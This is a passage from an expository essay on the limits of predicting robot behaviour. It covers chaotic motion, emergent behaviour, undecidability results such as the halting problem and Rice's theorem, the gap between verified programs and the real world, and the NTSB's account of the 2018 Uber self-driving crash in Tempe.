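They varied only two numbers, the strengths of these two kinds of connection. Depending on the settings, the ball moved in one of six regular patterns, including circles, forward meanders and star-shaped loops, or followed a chaotic path. Then they cut the three neurons off from the body and the floor by feeding each one its target position instead of the position its weight had reached. The isolated neurons fell into the same rhythm at every setting they tried, including those that had produced chaotic paths. That rhythm corresponds to rolling in circles, so all the other patterns, and the chaos, depended on feedback from the body and the ground.

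Martin and colleagues' result is cleaner than Nehmzow and Walker's because a simulation has no stray noise, but their robot had no task. A program that steers towards a target corrects errors as it goes, and this one had no target. The two results are also more compatible than they look, because Martin and colleagues found chaos at only some settings. People's choices therefore mattered, but someone who studied only the three neurons would never have found out which settings produced chaos.

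In other simulations, too, the exponent is a property of the whole system. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the factors that affect it as the robot's physics, how many of its movements the motors control, the control policy, and damping, the friction-like resistance that drains energy from a movement. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared learned policies with a controller that did nothing, and found that the policies changed how stable the simulated machines were. Two leading training methods produced stable motion in simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but every method produced chaotic motion in standing, walking and running tasks, where runs that started only 0.0001 units apart later diverged widely. So the broad result of a simulated robot's motion, such as walking forwards, can be predictable even when the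 exact position of its legs is not.

Engineers can use this dependence to make robots more predictable. Fadini and Coros (2024), in *Enhancing Robotic System Robustness via Lyapunov Exponent-Based Optimization*, used an optimisation program to adjust the body and controller of a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target. The program shortened the outer link from 1 m to 10 cm and increased the damping in both joints at least fourfold. From 100 random starting positions and speeds, the new arm settled on its target faster and more steadily than the old one. They measured robustness by the sum of the system's Lyapunov exponents, one for each direction in which states can differ. This choice is questionable because a system with a positive exponent can be chaotic even when the other exponents make the sum negative.

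Other designers want unpredictability. *On the use of chaotic dynamics for mobile network design and analysis* (2023) surveys robots deliberately programmed to follow chaotic equations. Nakamura and Sekiguchi steered a mobile robot with such equations and showed that it covered an area better than a robot on a random walk. Volos and colleagues built a path planner whose main advantages were efficient coverage and unpredictable routes. This might suit a night patrol, because burglars should not be able to learn its route. Even if Nehmzow and Walker are right that the program determines how predictable a robot is, its makers may have good reasons to choose a program that makes it hard to predict.

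Someone who chooses such a program can still make some forecasts. In the chaotic mode, the average distance Martin and colleagues' ball had covered grew with the square root of time, so it needed about a hundred times as long to get ten times as far. A person can rely on that average without knowing where the ball will be at any given moment.

### Behaviour that appears nowhere in the program

Emergent behaviour arises when the program's parts, the robot's body and the surroundings interact, and is not itself written in the program. Lin and colleagues offered it as one reason to distrust the popular belief that robots do only what they were programmed to do. The best-known examples suggest that emergent behaviour is not a kind of unpredictability, though people often treat it as one.

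In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described an ant on a beach. The ant climbs a dune at an angle, detours round a pebble and weaves its way home. Simon imagined that a friend shown an unlabelled sketch of the path might take it for the track of a skier or of a boat sailing upwind between islands. The path is complicated, but Simon attributed the complexity to the surface of the beach, not to the ant. He thought engineers could build an artificial ant with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes obliquely and going round obstacles it cannot cross, and asked how different its behaviour would be from the real ant's.

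To forecast this machine's route, an observer would need its rules, which take up a few lines, and a map of the beach accurate to the pebble, which would be enormous and out of date with the next tide. Nehmzow and Walker found that the surroundings hardly mattered, but they were measuring how quickly an observer would lose the ability to predict their robot's position. Obstructions in the arena did not change that rate, though they did change where the robot went.

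The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg went further in his book *Vehicles* (1984), which describes a series of imaginary carts. Two of them have a light sensor on each side at the front and a separate motor for each back wheel. Each motor runs faster when the sensor connected to it receives more light. In the first cart, each sensor is connected to the motor on its own side. A lamp to the left speeds up the left wheel, so the cart turns right, away from the lamp, and slows down as the light fades. In the second cart, the wires are crossed. The same lamp speeds up the right wheel, so the cart turns left and drives toward the lamp, speeding up until it hits it. Braitenberg jokingly called the first cart a coward and the second aggressive.

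No component of either cart represents fleeing or attacking, yet anyone who follows the wiring can predict both in about a minute. Prediction soon gets harder. When Braitenberg made the motors speed up as light increased to a certain level and slow down beyond it, he warned readers that they would struggle to imagine how many kinds of behaviour could result. The carts are imaginary, but Shalizi notes in a review of the book that people could build all of them and had built very similar devices by the 1950s.

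The introduction to a simulator called *Braitenberg Vehicles* describes Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", which is that guessing a machine's internal structure by watching it is much harder than building a structure that produces the behaviour. Someone who watched the second cart smash a lamp, but didn't know its wiring, would probably suspect something much more elaborate than two crossed wires.

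The roboticist Rodney Brooks used the same approach in real robots. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), he built a controller out of layers that each produce a complete behaviour. He listed eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects, wandering and exploring up to reasoning about how objects behave. Higher layers can suppress the output of lower ones, which keep running. The modules that make up the layers run without a common clock, so what the robot does can depend on which signal arrives first.

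Herbert, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its arm and its wheels had separate modules that never exchanged messages, and no module kept any information for more than three seconds. The arm's modules monitored the wheels, so when the vision module had lined the robot up with a can and the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to reach. The hand closed whenever something broke a light beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also carry off a can that a person handed to it. It did not plan routes or build maps, though people who watched it thought it did.

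Emergent behaviour can be the whole purpose of a design. Herbert's program did not contain the sequence of finding a can, grasping it and returning with it, but its designers wanted that result and arranged the modules to produce it.

### Surprise as a test

By the late 1990s, researchers who simulated or built lifelike machines were calling so much of what they saw emergent that the word had become controversial. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test inspired by Turing's test for intelligence. It has three conditions:

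- **Design:** The designer builds the system by describing small, local interactions in one language, such as rules for a single step.
- **Observation:** An observer who knows the design fully describes what the whole system does in another language, such as the shapes it makes.
- **Surprise:** The observer finds the link between the two descriptions non-obvious, and is surprised.

Ronald and colleagues tried the test on four cases. One was Langton's ant, a simulated creature on a grid of black and white squares. On a white square it paints the square black and turns right, and on a black square it paints the square white and turns left. Then it moves forward one square. After a long and messy period it starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip that extends endlessly in one direction. The researchers judged this emergent, along with the nests that simulated wasps built from simple rules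 for placing bricks.

Langton's ant is unpredictable for a different reason than the Pioneer. Every square has an exact colour, so there is no measurement error, and anyone can find out what the ant will do by running the program. The highway surprises people because they can't see it coming from the rules. Mathematicians have proved that, for some programs, no general method can work out this kind of long-run behaviour in advance. A simulator can predict the Pioneer's movements only for a short time, because nobody can give it the exact starting state.

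The third case was a simulated flock of birds that follow three rules: keep clear of neighbours, match their heading and stay close to them. The flock parts around obstacles and joins up again. Ronald and colleagues accepted that this was clearly emergent when a programmer first showed it in 1987, but suggested that it might no longer count as emergent, because computer animators had used the technique so widely that it surprised nobody. The last case was a real robot by the computer scientist Luc Steels. It followed walls because one behaviour steered it towards them and another steered it away from obstacles. Steels had called its wall following emergent because no part of the program sensed or used the robot's distance from the wall as such. Ronald and colleagues disagreed, arguing that anyone who knows the two behaviours can readily deduce the result.

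Two years later Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, applied the test to engineering. A mail cart that follows painted lines should never surprise its makers. They contrasted the cart with an imaginary rubbish-collecting robot whose program came from simulated evolution, which keeps the best of many random variations. The robot's engineer knows from tests that it picks up 72% of the rubbish, but cannot fully explain how. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise", because the engineer expects to be puzzled and can still set limits on what will happen.

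The roboticist Ronald Arkin has asked why nobody can predict exactly what a robot will do, given that the functions combining its behaviours are algorithms and contain no surprises. Judging by the Pioneer, much of the reason is that the functions always give the same output for the same input, but the input comes from a room that nobody has measured exactly.

### Whether "emergent" only names the observer's ignorance

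A sceptic can use the flock to argue against the whole idea of emergence. The simulated birds did not change between 1987 and 1999, yet their flocking may have stopped being emergent. If so, the word describes the observers rather than the birds. Arkin raised a similar doubt when he asked whether the surprise comes only from a poor analysis of the building blocks. The computer designer Danny Hillis complained in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden* that the concept doesn't show builders how to construct a thinking machine or explain why it would work.

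The sceptic is right about emergence as Ronald and colleagues define it. They would probably not object, since they say that whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends on how sophisticated the observer is. An engineer who only writes "emergent behaviour" in an accident report has not explained why the robot behaved as it did.

Other definitions do not depend on surprise. Martius and Olbrich (2015), in *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, measure the structure in a robot's movements by how much information, in bits, its past contains about its future. A robot that jerks about at random scores low because its past movements are little help in predicting the next ones, and one that stands still scores low because there is almost nothing to predict. The score doesn't depend on how clever the observer is, but it does depend on how finely the observer measures the robot, and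 for a deterministic system it grows without limit as the measurements become more precise. Observers who use the same instruments and methods should still get much the same number.

Steels's criterion also avoids relying on surprise, but in a different way that is more useful to engineers. If no line of the program mentions the distance to the wall, a technician who wants the robot to keep 10 cm further away has to change the balance between seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, then check what else has changed. This remains true even after everyone understands how the robot works.

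On this criterion, emergent behaviour can be easy to forecast, as with Steels's robot and Braitenberg's first two carts. But a chaotic path can come from an equation that a programmer deliberately typed in, as in the robots of Nakamura and Sekiguchi.

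## What can be worked out from a robot's program alone

The Pioneer's movements were hard to forecast because nobody could measure its starting state precisely enough. But even with a robot's complete program, an exact record of every input, and unlimited time and paper, an inspector would have no general method for answering every question about the program. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no such method can exist, even though everything a program does follows from its instructions.

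### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten stops, while one whose second line is "go back to line 1" runs forever. The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will stop.

The obvious way to check whether a program ever stops is to run it and watch. This can prove that the program stops, but never that it doesn't, because a program still running after a million steps might stop at the next one.

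The computer scientist Christopher Strachey wrote that Turing explained a proof to him in a railway carriage in 1953, and that he promptly forgot the details. In a letter to *The Computer Journal*, Strachey (1965) published a version short enough to remember. Suppose somebody has written a checker, T, that examines any program and correctly reports whether it stops. Then a programmer can use T as a part of a new program, P:

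1. Ask T whether P stops.
2. If the answer is yes, loop forever.
3. If the answer is no, stop.

If the checker T answers that P stops, P loops forever, and if T answers that P doesn't stop, P stops. T is wrong about P either way, so no checker can be right about every program. A faster computer would not help, because the proof makes no assumption about how long T takes.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, studied machines that print digits forever, and proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. This is closer to the problem with robots than asking whether a program will finish. A robot's controller isn't supposed to finish either, and people want to know whether it will ever issue a particular command.

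### Will it ever squeeze too hard?

Suppose a robot's gripper should never press with more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg object. An inspector would like a method that determines whether any given gripper program will ever command more force than that.

A method that could always determine from a program whether a gripper will ever exceed its force limit would also solve the halting problem. For any program B, one can write a gripper program that keeps the gripper still while it works through B's instructions, then commands 60 newtons if B finishes. This program exceeds the limit if and only if B finishes, so the method could determine whether any program finishes, which is impossible.

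Henry Gordon Rice generalised this trick in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. Rice's theorem is that no general method can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. "Non-trivial" only means that some programs have the property and others lack it. Take the property of adding numbers correctly. A program that loops forever on every input lacks it, and some program, G, has it. For any program B, write a new program that first runs B and then does whatever G does. If B stops, the new program adds correctly. If B runs forever, the new program never produces an answer. A test for correct addition would therefore be a test for halting. (If the program that loops forever happens to have the property in question, the same argument works for the opposite property.)

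The theorem is about what a program computes, so it doesn't apply to how the program is written. For example, anyone can find out whether a program contains the word "gripper" by searching its text.

### A guard who reads the code

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, used these theorems to argue against the hope that engineers could make armed robots morally better than soldiers by programming the laws of war into them. They built four variants of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide what to do about a runaway trolley. Three are hard for familiar reasons. For example, there may be people on both tracks, or a villainess may be pulling a switch that has rusted in place, which the person who could shoot her doesn't know.

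In the last variant, nobody hides anything and nothing happens by chance. The villainess, who says she has repented, hands over the complete code of the software she has written for an automatic switch. A robot guard must detain her if the software would ever send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. The code determines which choice is right, but no guard that runs on a program can choose correctly for every piece of software she might bring.

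She might also promise that her software always finishes quickly, which rules out infinite loops. Englert and colleagues proved that this doesn't help. For any program B, someone can write switch software that responds to a signal of n digits by running the first n steps of B. If B finishes within those steps, the software misdirects the trolley, and otherwise it stops harmlessly. Every run is short, but if B needs a million steps to finish, the software misdirects the trolley only when the signal has at least a million digits. The guard can easily test any one signal but can't test them all, because there are infinitely many.

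The proof is sound, but it supports a ban on armed robots less strongly than Englert and colleagues suggest. The guard is bound to fail because it must judge any software a possible enemy might write and must never detain an innocent engineer permanently. A guard that released only engineers whose software it could prove harmless would never let a dangerous switch through, though it would detain some innocent people. Englert and colleagues admit that the hard cases may be rare and contrived, and add that "most" programs is surprisingly hard to define when there are infinitely many.

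They also fear that governments could use the theorem to excuse a robot's war crime as "an unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception". That would be a bad excuse, because governments could still choose not to send out a robot whose program nobody could check.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) takes the argument further, claiming that a moral agent must be able to reach new decisions in all circumstances and in time, and that no "Moral Checking Machine" could establish with certainty that a given machine always will. But a programmer can add a timer so that a robot considers its options for at most two seconds and then brakes. Anyone reading the code can see that this robot will always do something. The paper would answer that a machine which falls back on an action settled earlier isn't acting morally. That may be right, but it is a claim about morality that the halting problem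 doesn't support.

### Programs joined to moving bodies

A robot's program affects quantities that change continuously, such as the robot's speed and battery charge. Computer scientists model the program and these quantities together as a hybrid automaton, which has a set of modes, a rule for how each quantity changes in each mode, and rules for when to switch modes. A robot vacuum might have a cleaning mode in which the charge falls, a charging mode in which it rises, and a rule to switch to charging when the charge gets low. Checking that the robot is safe then means checking whether the automaton can ever get from its starting state to a bad state, such as having a flat battery in the middle of the floor. This is called a reachability problem.

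Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, looked for the boundary between models where a general method can always answer this question and models where none can. In the journal version, Henzinger and colleagues (1998) give the example of a water tank whose level rises by 1 to 3 cm per second with the valve in one position and falls by 2 to 4 cm per second with it in the other. The exact rates are unknown, so the level could change in infinitely many ways, but an inspector can cover them all by calculating with the limits. If the level starts at 50 cm and the tank fills for 10 seconds, it ends up between 60 and 80 cm. After another 10 seconds of draining, it is between 20 and 60 cm.

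Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability is decidable when the rates have fixed limits like these and the model meets two further conditions. No rule may compare quantities that change at different rates, and whenever the limits on a quantity's rate change, the quantity must jump to a new value from a fixed range. The second condition is very restrictive, because turning a valve doesn't reset the water level and a robot that slows down doesn't jump to a new position.

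Without these conditions, reachability becomes undecidable even for very simple models, such as one with ordinary clocks and a single stopwatch, which can pause and later continue from the same reading. The proof uses clock readings to store numbers. A reading of 2 stands for 0, a reading of 1 for 1, a half for 2, a quarter for 3, and so on, so halving the reading adds one to the stored number and doubling it subtracts one. The stopwatch makes the halving and doubling possible. Two stored numbers are enough to imitate any computer program, so a method that could always decide reachability would also solve the halting problem.

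Mitra concludes in the lecture slides *Reachability analysis* that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for this class of models. No method works for every model in the class, but many individual models can be verified. Researchers have verified practical examples with the help of HyTech, a program that tracks whole sets of possible states much as the tank calculation does. Given enough time and memory, HyTech will find a bad state if one is reachable, but it may run forever if none is.

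The proof also relies on a precision that no robot has. If the clocks count in seconds, the number 30 is represented by a reading of about two billionths of a second, and 60 by a reading a billion times smaller. A real clock would be too imprecise to store numbers well below 60. This undecidability is a property of the mathematical model, and a robot with a stopwatch may be quite easy to analyse.

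### One program at a time

The theorems rule out a single method for all programs, which leaves open how hard any particular program is. Imagine a gripper program that tries every combination of positive whole numbers a, b and c, with every exponent n from 3 upwards, and squeezes with 60 newtons if it finds that

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

Suppose a robot is programmed to search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and to squeeze its gripper only if it finds them. A student could write this program in about ten lines, but in 1990 nobody could have said for certain whether the robot would ever squeeze. Andrew Wiles settled the question in 1994 by proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no such numbers exist. No general method gave the answer, and the proof required new mathematics and came about three and a half centuries after Fermat stated the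 theorem.

On many real computers, though, the gripper would squeeze. A small controller might store whole numbers in 32 bits, keeping only the last 32 binary digits of any number too large to fit. The cube of 2048 is 2^33, whose last 32 binary digits are all zeros, so the controller would store it as 0. When the search reached a = b = c = 2048 with n = 3, if not before, the program would find that 0 + 0 = 0 and close the gripper. Wiles's proof doesn't rule this out, because it is about true whole numbers and not the controller's 32-bit arithmetic. An inspector who has the program but doesn't know what machine it runs on can therefore get the answer wrong even with a correct proof.

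### Counting the states of a small computer

The halting problem seems to be solvable for real computers, because their memory is limited. A deterministic computer that receives no new inputs must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. An inspector could in principle run any program until one of these happened, and so learn whether it halts.

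But this may take too long. One kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so it has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466. A computer that had checked a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. Most robots have far more than a kilobyte of memory, and they receive new inputs all the time.

There are better ways to inspect a program than checking its states one by one. Suppose the last instruction before the gripper's motor replaces any command above 50 newtons with 50, and no other part of the program can send commands to the motor. Then every one of the 10^2466 states leads to a command of 50 newtons or less, and the inspector can see this without examining any of them. The same instruction would also limit the commands from the program that searches for Fermat's numbers, whatever its arithmetic does. The guarantee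 covers only the command, and a faulty motor might still press harder.

Designers can choose to write programs that are easy to check in this way. For example, a program that never repeats an instruction is certain to finish. Englert and colleagues wanted the law to require every producer of an intelligent machine to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. The producer, who ought to know why the program works, would have the hard task of finding the proof, and checking it would be routine. Engineers have produced such proofs for some real systems.

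### When no shortcut exists

A robot moving at 2 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops after 2 metres. A simple formula gives this distance without simulating every turn of the wheels. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, argued that many systems have no such shortcut. He called them computationally irreducible, meaning that we can find out what they will do only by simulating them step by step or watching them.

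Wolfram argues that a shortcut works only when the predictor can do more sophisticated calculations than the system it predicts. A system that can act as a general-purpose computer can perform any calculation the predictor can, so the predictor has no such advantage. Wolfram also points out in *A New Kind of Science* that irreducibility, unlike chaos, would remain a problem even for someone who knew everything about the system.

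One of the simplest systems that can imitate any computer is a row of black and white cells that all update together at each step, following a rule called rule 110. A cell turns white if it and its two neighbours are all the same colour, or if only its left neighbour is black. Otherwise it turns black. It is much less clear how common such systems are in nature. In 1985 Wolfram proposed as a thesis that they are common, but he had proofs for only a few.

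Irreducibility limits how many of a program's steps a forecaster can skip, but the forecaster can still run those steps on a faster computer. If a robot's computer needs 10 seconds to reach a decision, a computer ten times as fast can run the same program on the same inputs in one second. Simulating the program in advance therefore forecasts the robot's decision accurately, but only for the inputs assumed in the simulation. If a robot reads a single sensor 20 times a second, and each reading can take any of 1,000 values, the robot could receive any of 10^60 different series of readings in one second, and each simulation covers only one of them.

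In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that people rarely need every detail. For each of the 256 rules of the same type as rule 110, they grouped the cells into blocks and looked for a simpler rule that would correctly describe the blocks. They found one for 240 of the 256.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and recorded only whether each block was completely black. A block is black only if it and both its neighbours were black three steps earlier, so a stretch of black blocks loses one block at each end every three steps. A stretch of ten black blocks will be gone after 15 steps, whatever the surrounding cells do.

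Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, which weakens the example. Rule 110 certainly is, and the only easy forecast Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it was that the pattern white-black-white-black-white never appears after the starting row. They rightly called this trivial as a description of rule 110, but a forecast of this kind would be very useful to someone inspecting a robot. "This pattern will never appear" has the same form as "this gripper will never command more than 50 newtons", and it holds even though nobody can predict the system's detailed future without working through the steps.

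### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right. It permits one that answers "safe" only when it has a proof, and otherwise answers "don't know". Such a checker never passes a dangerous program, but it must reject some harmless ones. Even a checker that always answers "don't know" meets this description. The theorem alone doesn't show how useful a good checker can be, because that depends on which programs people actually write.

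A "don't know" is less of a problem for someone who can change the program. An engineer who gets one about their own gripper program can add the instruction that limits the force and try again. The guard in the story about the switch cannot rewrite the villainess's software, so it has to detain her or take a risk. The buyer of a finished robot is often in the same position.

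## What engineers know about a robot they built and what they assume

The engineers who built a robot can do things its buyer cannot. They can read the program, change it, and ask the colleague who wrote a puzzling line what it is for. If anyone can predict what the robot will do, they should be able to. But a team has several kinds of knowledge about its robot:

- the code, meaning the robot's instructions and the numbers in them
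- a theory of how the robot works, meaning the ability to explain why the code is as it is and what would happen if someone changed it
- a model of the world, meaning everything the code takes for granted about the places where the robot will work
- test results, meaning a record of what the robot did on particular occasions

Suppose a delivery robot stops whenever its laser scanner detects something less than a metre ahead. The code has no mistakes, the engineers can explain every line, and the robot has stopped for every box, pram and person in 500 tests. Then it drives into a glass door, because most of the laser light passes through the glass. The engineers' model of the world was wrong because they had assumed that every obstacle reflects laser light. In another robot, the model might be right and the code wrong, for example because a programmer typed 10 cm instead of 100.

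### What programmers carry in their heads

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text and its documentation come second. He called this understanding a "theory", in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. For Ryle, people have a theory of an activity if they can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers with a theory of their program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why they wrote it that way, and how best to change it when the world changes.

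Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can execute. One group had written a good one, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code and extensive written discussion of the design, and could ask the first group for advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the second group's compiler without the first group's advice. About ten years later, a member of the first group found that the original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions had made that structure useless.

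In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, though computers may go on running it and producing useful results. A robot with a dead program might work for years, but if it started to pause in one particular doorway, nobody could say whether this was a mistake or a precaution that a former employee had good reasons for.

Naur also held that rebuilding a program's theory from its documents alone is "strictly impossible", which is too strong. He relied on a few cases he had seen or heard about from people involved, and programmers do often work out what old code is for. A team can also write down much of its theory, for instance that a gripper stops at 50 newtons because 60 broke the eggs. The compiler story does show that a capable and motivated team can have all the code and documents and still misjudge how the program works.

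Programmers who do have the theory can be surprised too. Their theory covers the parts of the world they thought relevant to the program, but Naur admits that only someone "who understands the whole world" can decide which parts those are, and nobody understands all of it.

### Checking the model against the world

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the warning because the system was new, international tensions were not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth, a possibility the system's designers had not considered.

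In *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that a mathematical proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Engineers who prove a program correct compare it with a specification, and both rely on the same model of the world. If the model leaves out the moon, so does the specification, and the program can meet it and still raise the false alarm.

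Smith illustrates this with a program that is specified to take a number C and find A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and types in 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the programmer forgot to specify that neither factor should be 1. With that added, the program may return −1 and −14. Smith thought computer scientists should say that such proofs establish "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", because they show only that two descriptions agree.

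Verification compares the program with the model, but Smith argued that there was no theory of how a model relates to the world. Simulation doesn't fill this gap, because people also build simulators from models. If the delivery robot's designers never thought of glass doors, their simulated office won't have any. Smith had noticed a similar gap in traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by their metal, since a bicycle contains too little to change the signal.

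Since 1985, engineers have proved the correctness of programs much longer than the few hundred lines Smith gave as the limit. That doesn't weaken his argument, which is about what the proofs compare. In a later column that egdaylight quotes, the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson stated the practical consequence: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Similarly, Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by working exactly as ordered.

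Engineers can still check their models against the world to some extent. Smith himself mentions a robot arm that reaches for a wheel assembly on a conveyor belt and uses its force sensors to check whether the assembly's position matches the model. He also accepts that long use in the real setting is good evidence, and that models do better in regular, well-ordered settings such as warehouse inventories. But these checks cover only what people have seen, while a proof can cover every case the model contains, including cases that have never happened.

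### What successful tests leave open

In *An Application of Lyapunov Stability Analysis to Improve the Performance of NARMAX* (2009), the roboticists Akanyeti, Rañó and colleagues wrote that people understood too little about how robots interact with their surroundings to answer basic questions about which sensors matter most for a task, what would happen if one of them broke, and how a robot will behave in a place where nobody has tested it. They pointed out that driving through a door successfully 20 times does not guarantee that a robot will succeed the 21st time.

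Akanyeti and colleagues had a hand-written program that could drive a robot 60 cm wide through a 1-metre gap between two walls. They let it drive the robot from 23 starting positions, recorded the laser readings and turning speeds, and fitted a formula to the recordings. When the formula steered, the robot got through the gap from all 20 starting positions they tested inside the area where they had made the recordings. From 16 positions outside that area, it got through 15 times, and it steered worse the further away it started, although the hand-written program could still drive it safely from there. The 20 successes were therefore evidence only about how the formula steered from inside the recorded area.

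The formula has 49 terms, most of which multiply a number by one or two laser readings. Anyone with a pocket calculator can use it to work out how fast the robot will turn, so the team knew the code completely. But nobody can tell just by looking at the terms why the robot once missed the gap. To analyse the formula, Akanyeti and colleagues simplified it, then built another controller whose inputs people could interpret. They preferred such formulas to neural networks because mathematicians can analyse them, but the team still had to do that analysis.

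Ulrich Nehmzow, who worked on the door experiment, had made a similar complaint six years earlier. Nehmzow and Walker wrote that research on mobile robots had, with very few exceptions, relied on trial and error. Someone writes a program, watches the robot and changes the program until the behaviour is close enough to what they wanted. Nehmzow and Walker called the results "existence proofs", which show that a robot can do something in a narrow range of situations, but not how to make robots do it in general. Both complaints are old and are about small research robots. Companies that test driverless cars have far more money and recordings, but the same kind of gap has led to serious accidents.

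### A woman crossing the road in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had turned into a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but Uber's software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash using the car's recordings. The software had reported no fault in any sensor or system.

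The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. From then on the software tracked her, but it kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
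| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go from its previous positions and a typical goal for that kind of object. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane, for example, usually follow the lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. With no record of movement, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a classification lasted a little longer, it predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would travel along the next lane. The woman was crossing the road the whole time, as a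 plot of her earlier positions would have shown.

The designers also had not planned for people who cross outside crosswalks. The software gave unknown objects no goal, and it gave pedestrians one only if there was a crosswalk nearby. It could still have used a person's observed speed to predict that they would cross mid-block, but only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

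At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round her to the right. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before responding to any emergency that required very hard or very sudden braking. During that second it would check whether the danger was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. No alert sounded when the second began. If the danger remained afterwards, the software would brake hard if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently.

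The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber added the delay because the software might detect dangers that did not exist and brake violently for nothing. This was a sensible worry, since other vehicles had already run into the back of its test cars 25 times. Even without the delay, the car would probably have hit the woman. When the emergency began, it was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph, and Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking at once but kept to this limit would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With a limit four times as high, which Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at 20 to 25 mph, a speed at which pedestrians are much more likely to survive.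 But the radar had detected her more than four seconds before the emergency began, and a better prediction in that time would have allowed the car to stop.

Most of the facts that the design left out were available to Uber. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told the investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and Uber's training prepared them for it. The company therefore knew that people cross there and could have written this down in one sentence, unlike the knowledge that Naur thought impossible to express. But the rules for predicting where a pedestrian would go never included it.

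Uber's test results gave little warning, and a manager reading them would reasonably have worried about other drivers. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves in the previous 18 months. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them. The Uber car hit something in only two. It hit a bent post sticking out from a bicycle lane in one, and in the other the operator struck a parked car while swerving away from an oncoming vehicle.

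Uber's emergency rule also relied on the operator watching the road, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. But it also blamed Uber, because people are very poor at watching an automatic system that rarely fails. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Five months before the crash, the company had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

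The car's radar detected the woman in good time, though someone watching from the pavement would probably have guessed that the sensors had missed her. Only the recordings could show what happened next. This illustrates Braitenberg's point that inferring a machine's workings from its behaviour is harder than building the machine. The point also applies to engineers when their own robot does something they did not expect, although they may think that having built it exempts them. Without recordings, they might do little better than the person on the pavement.

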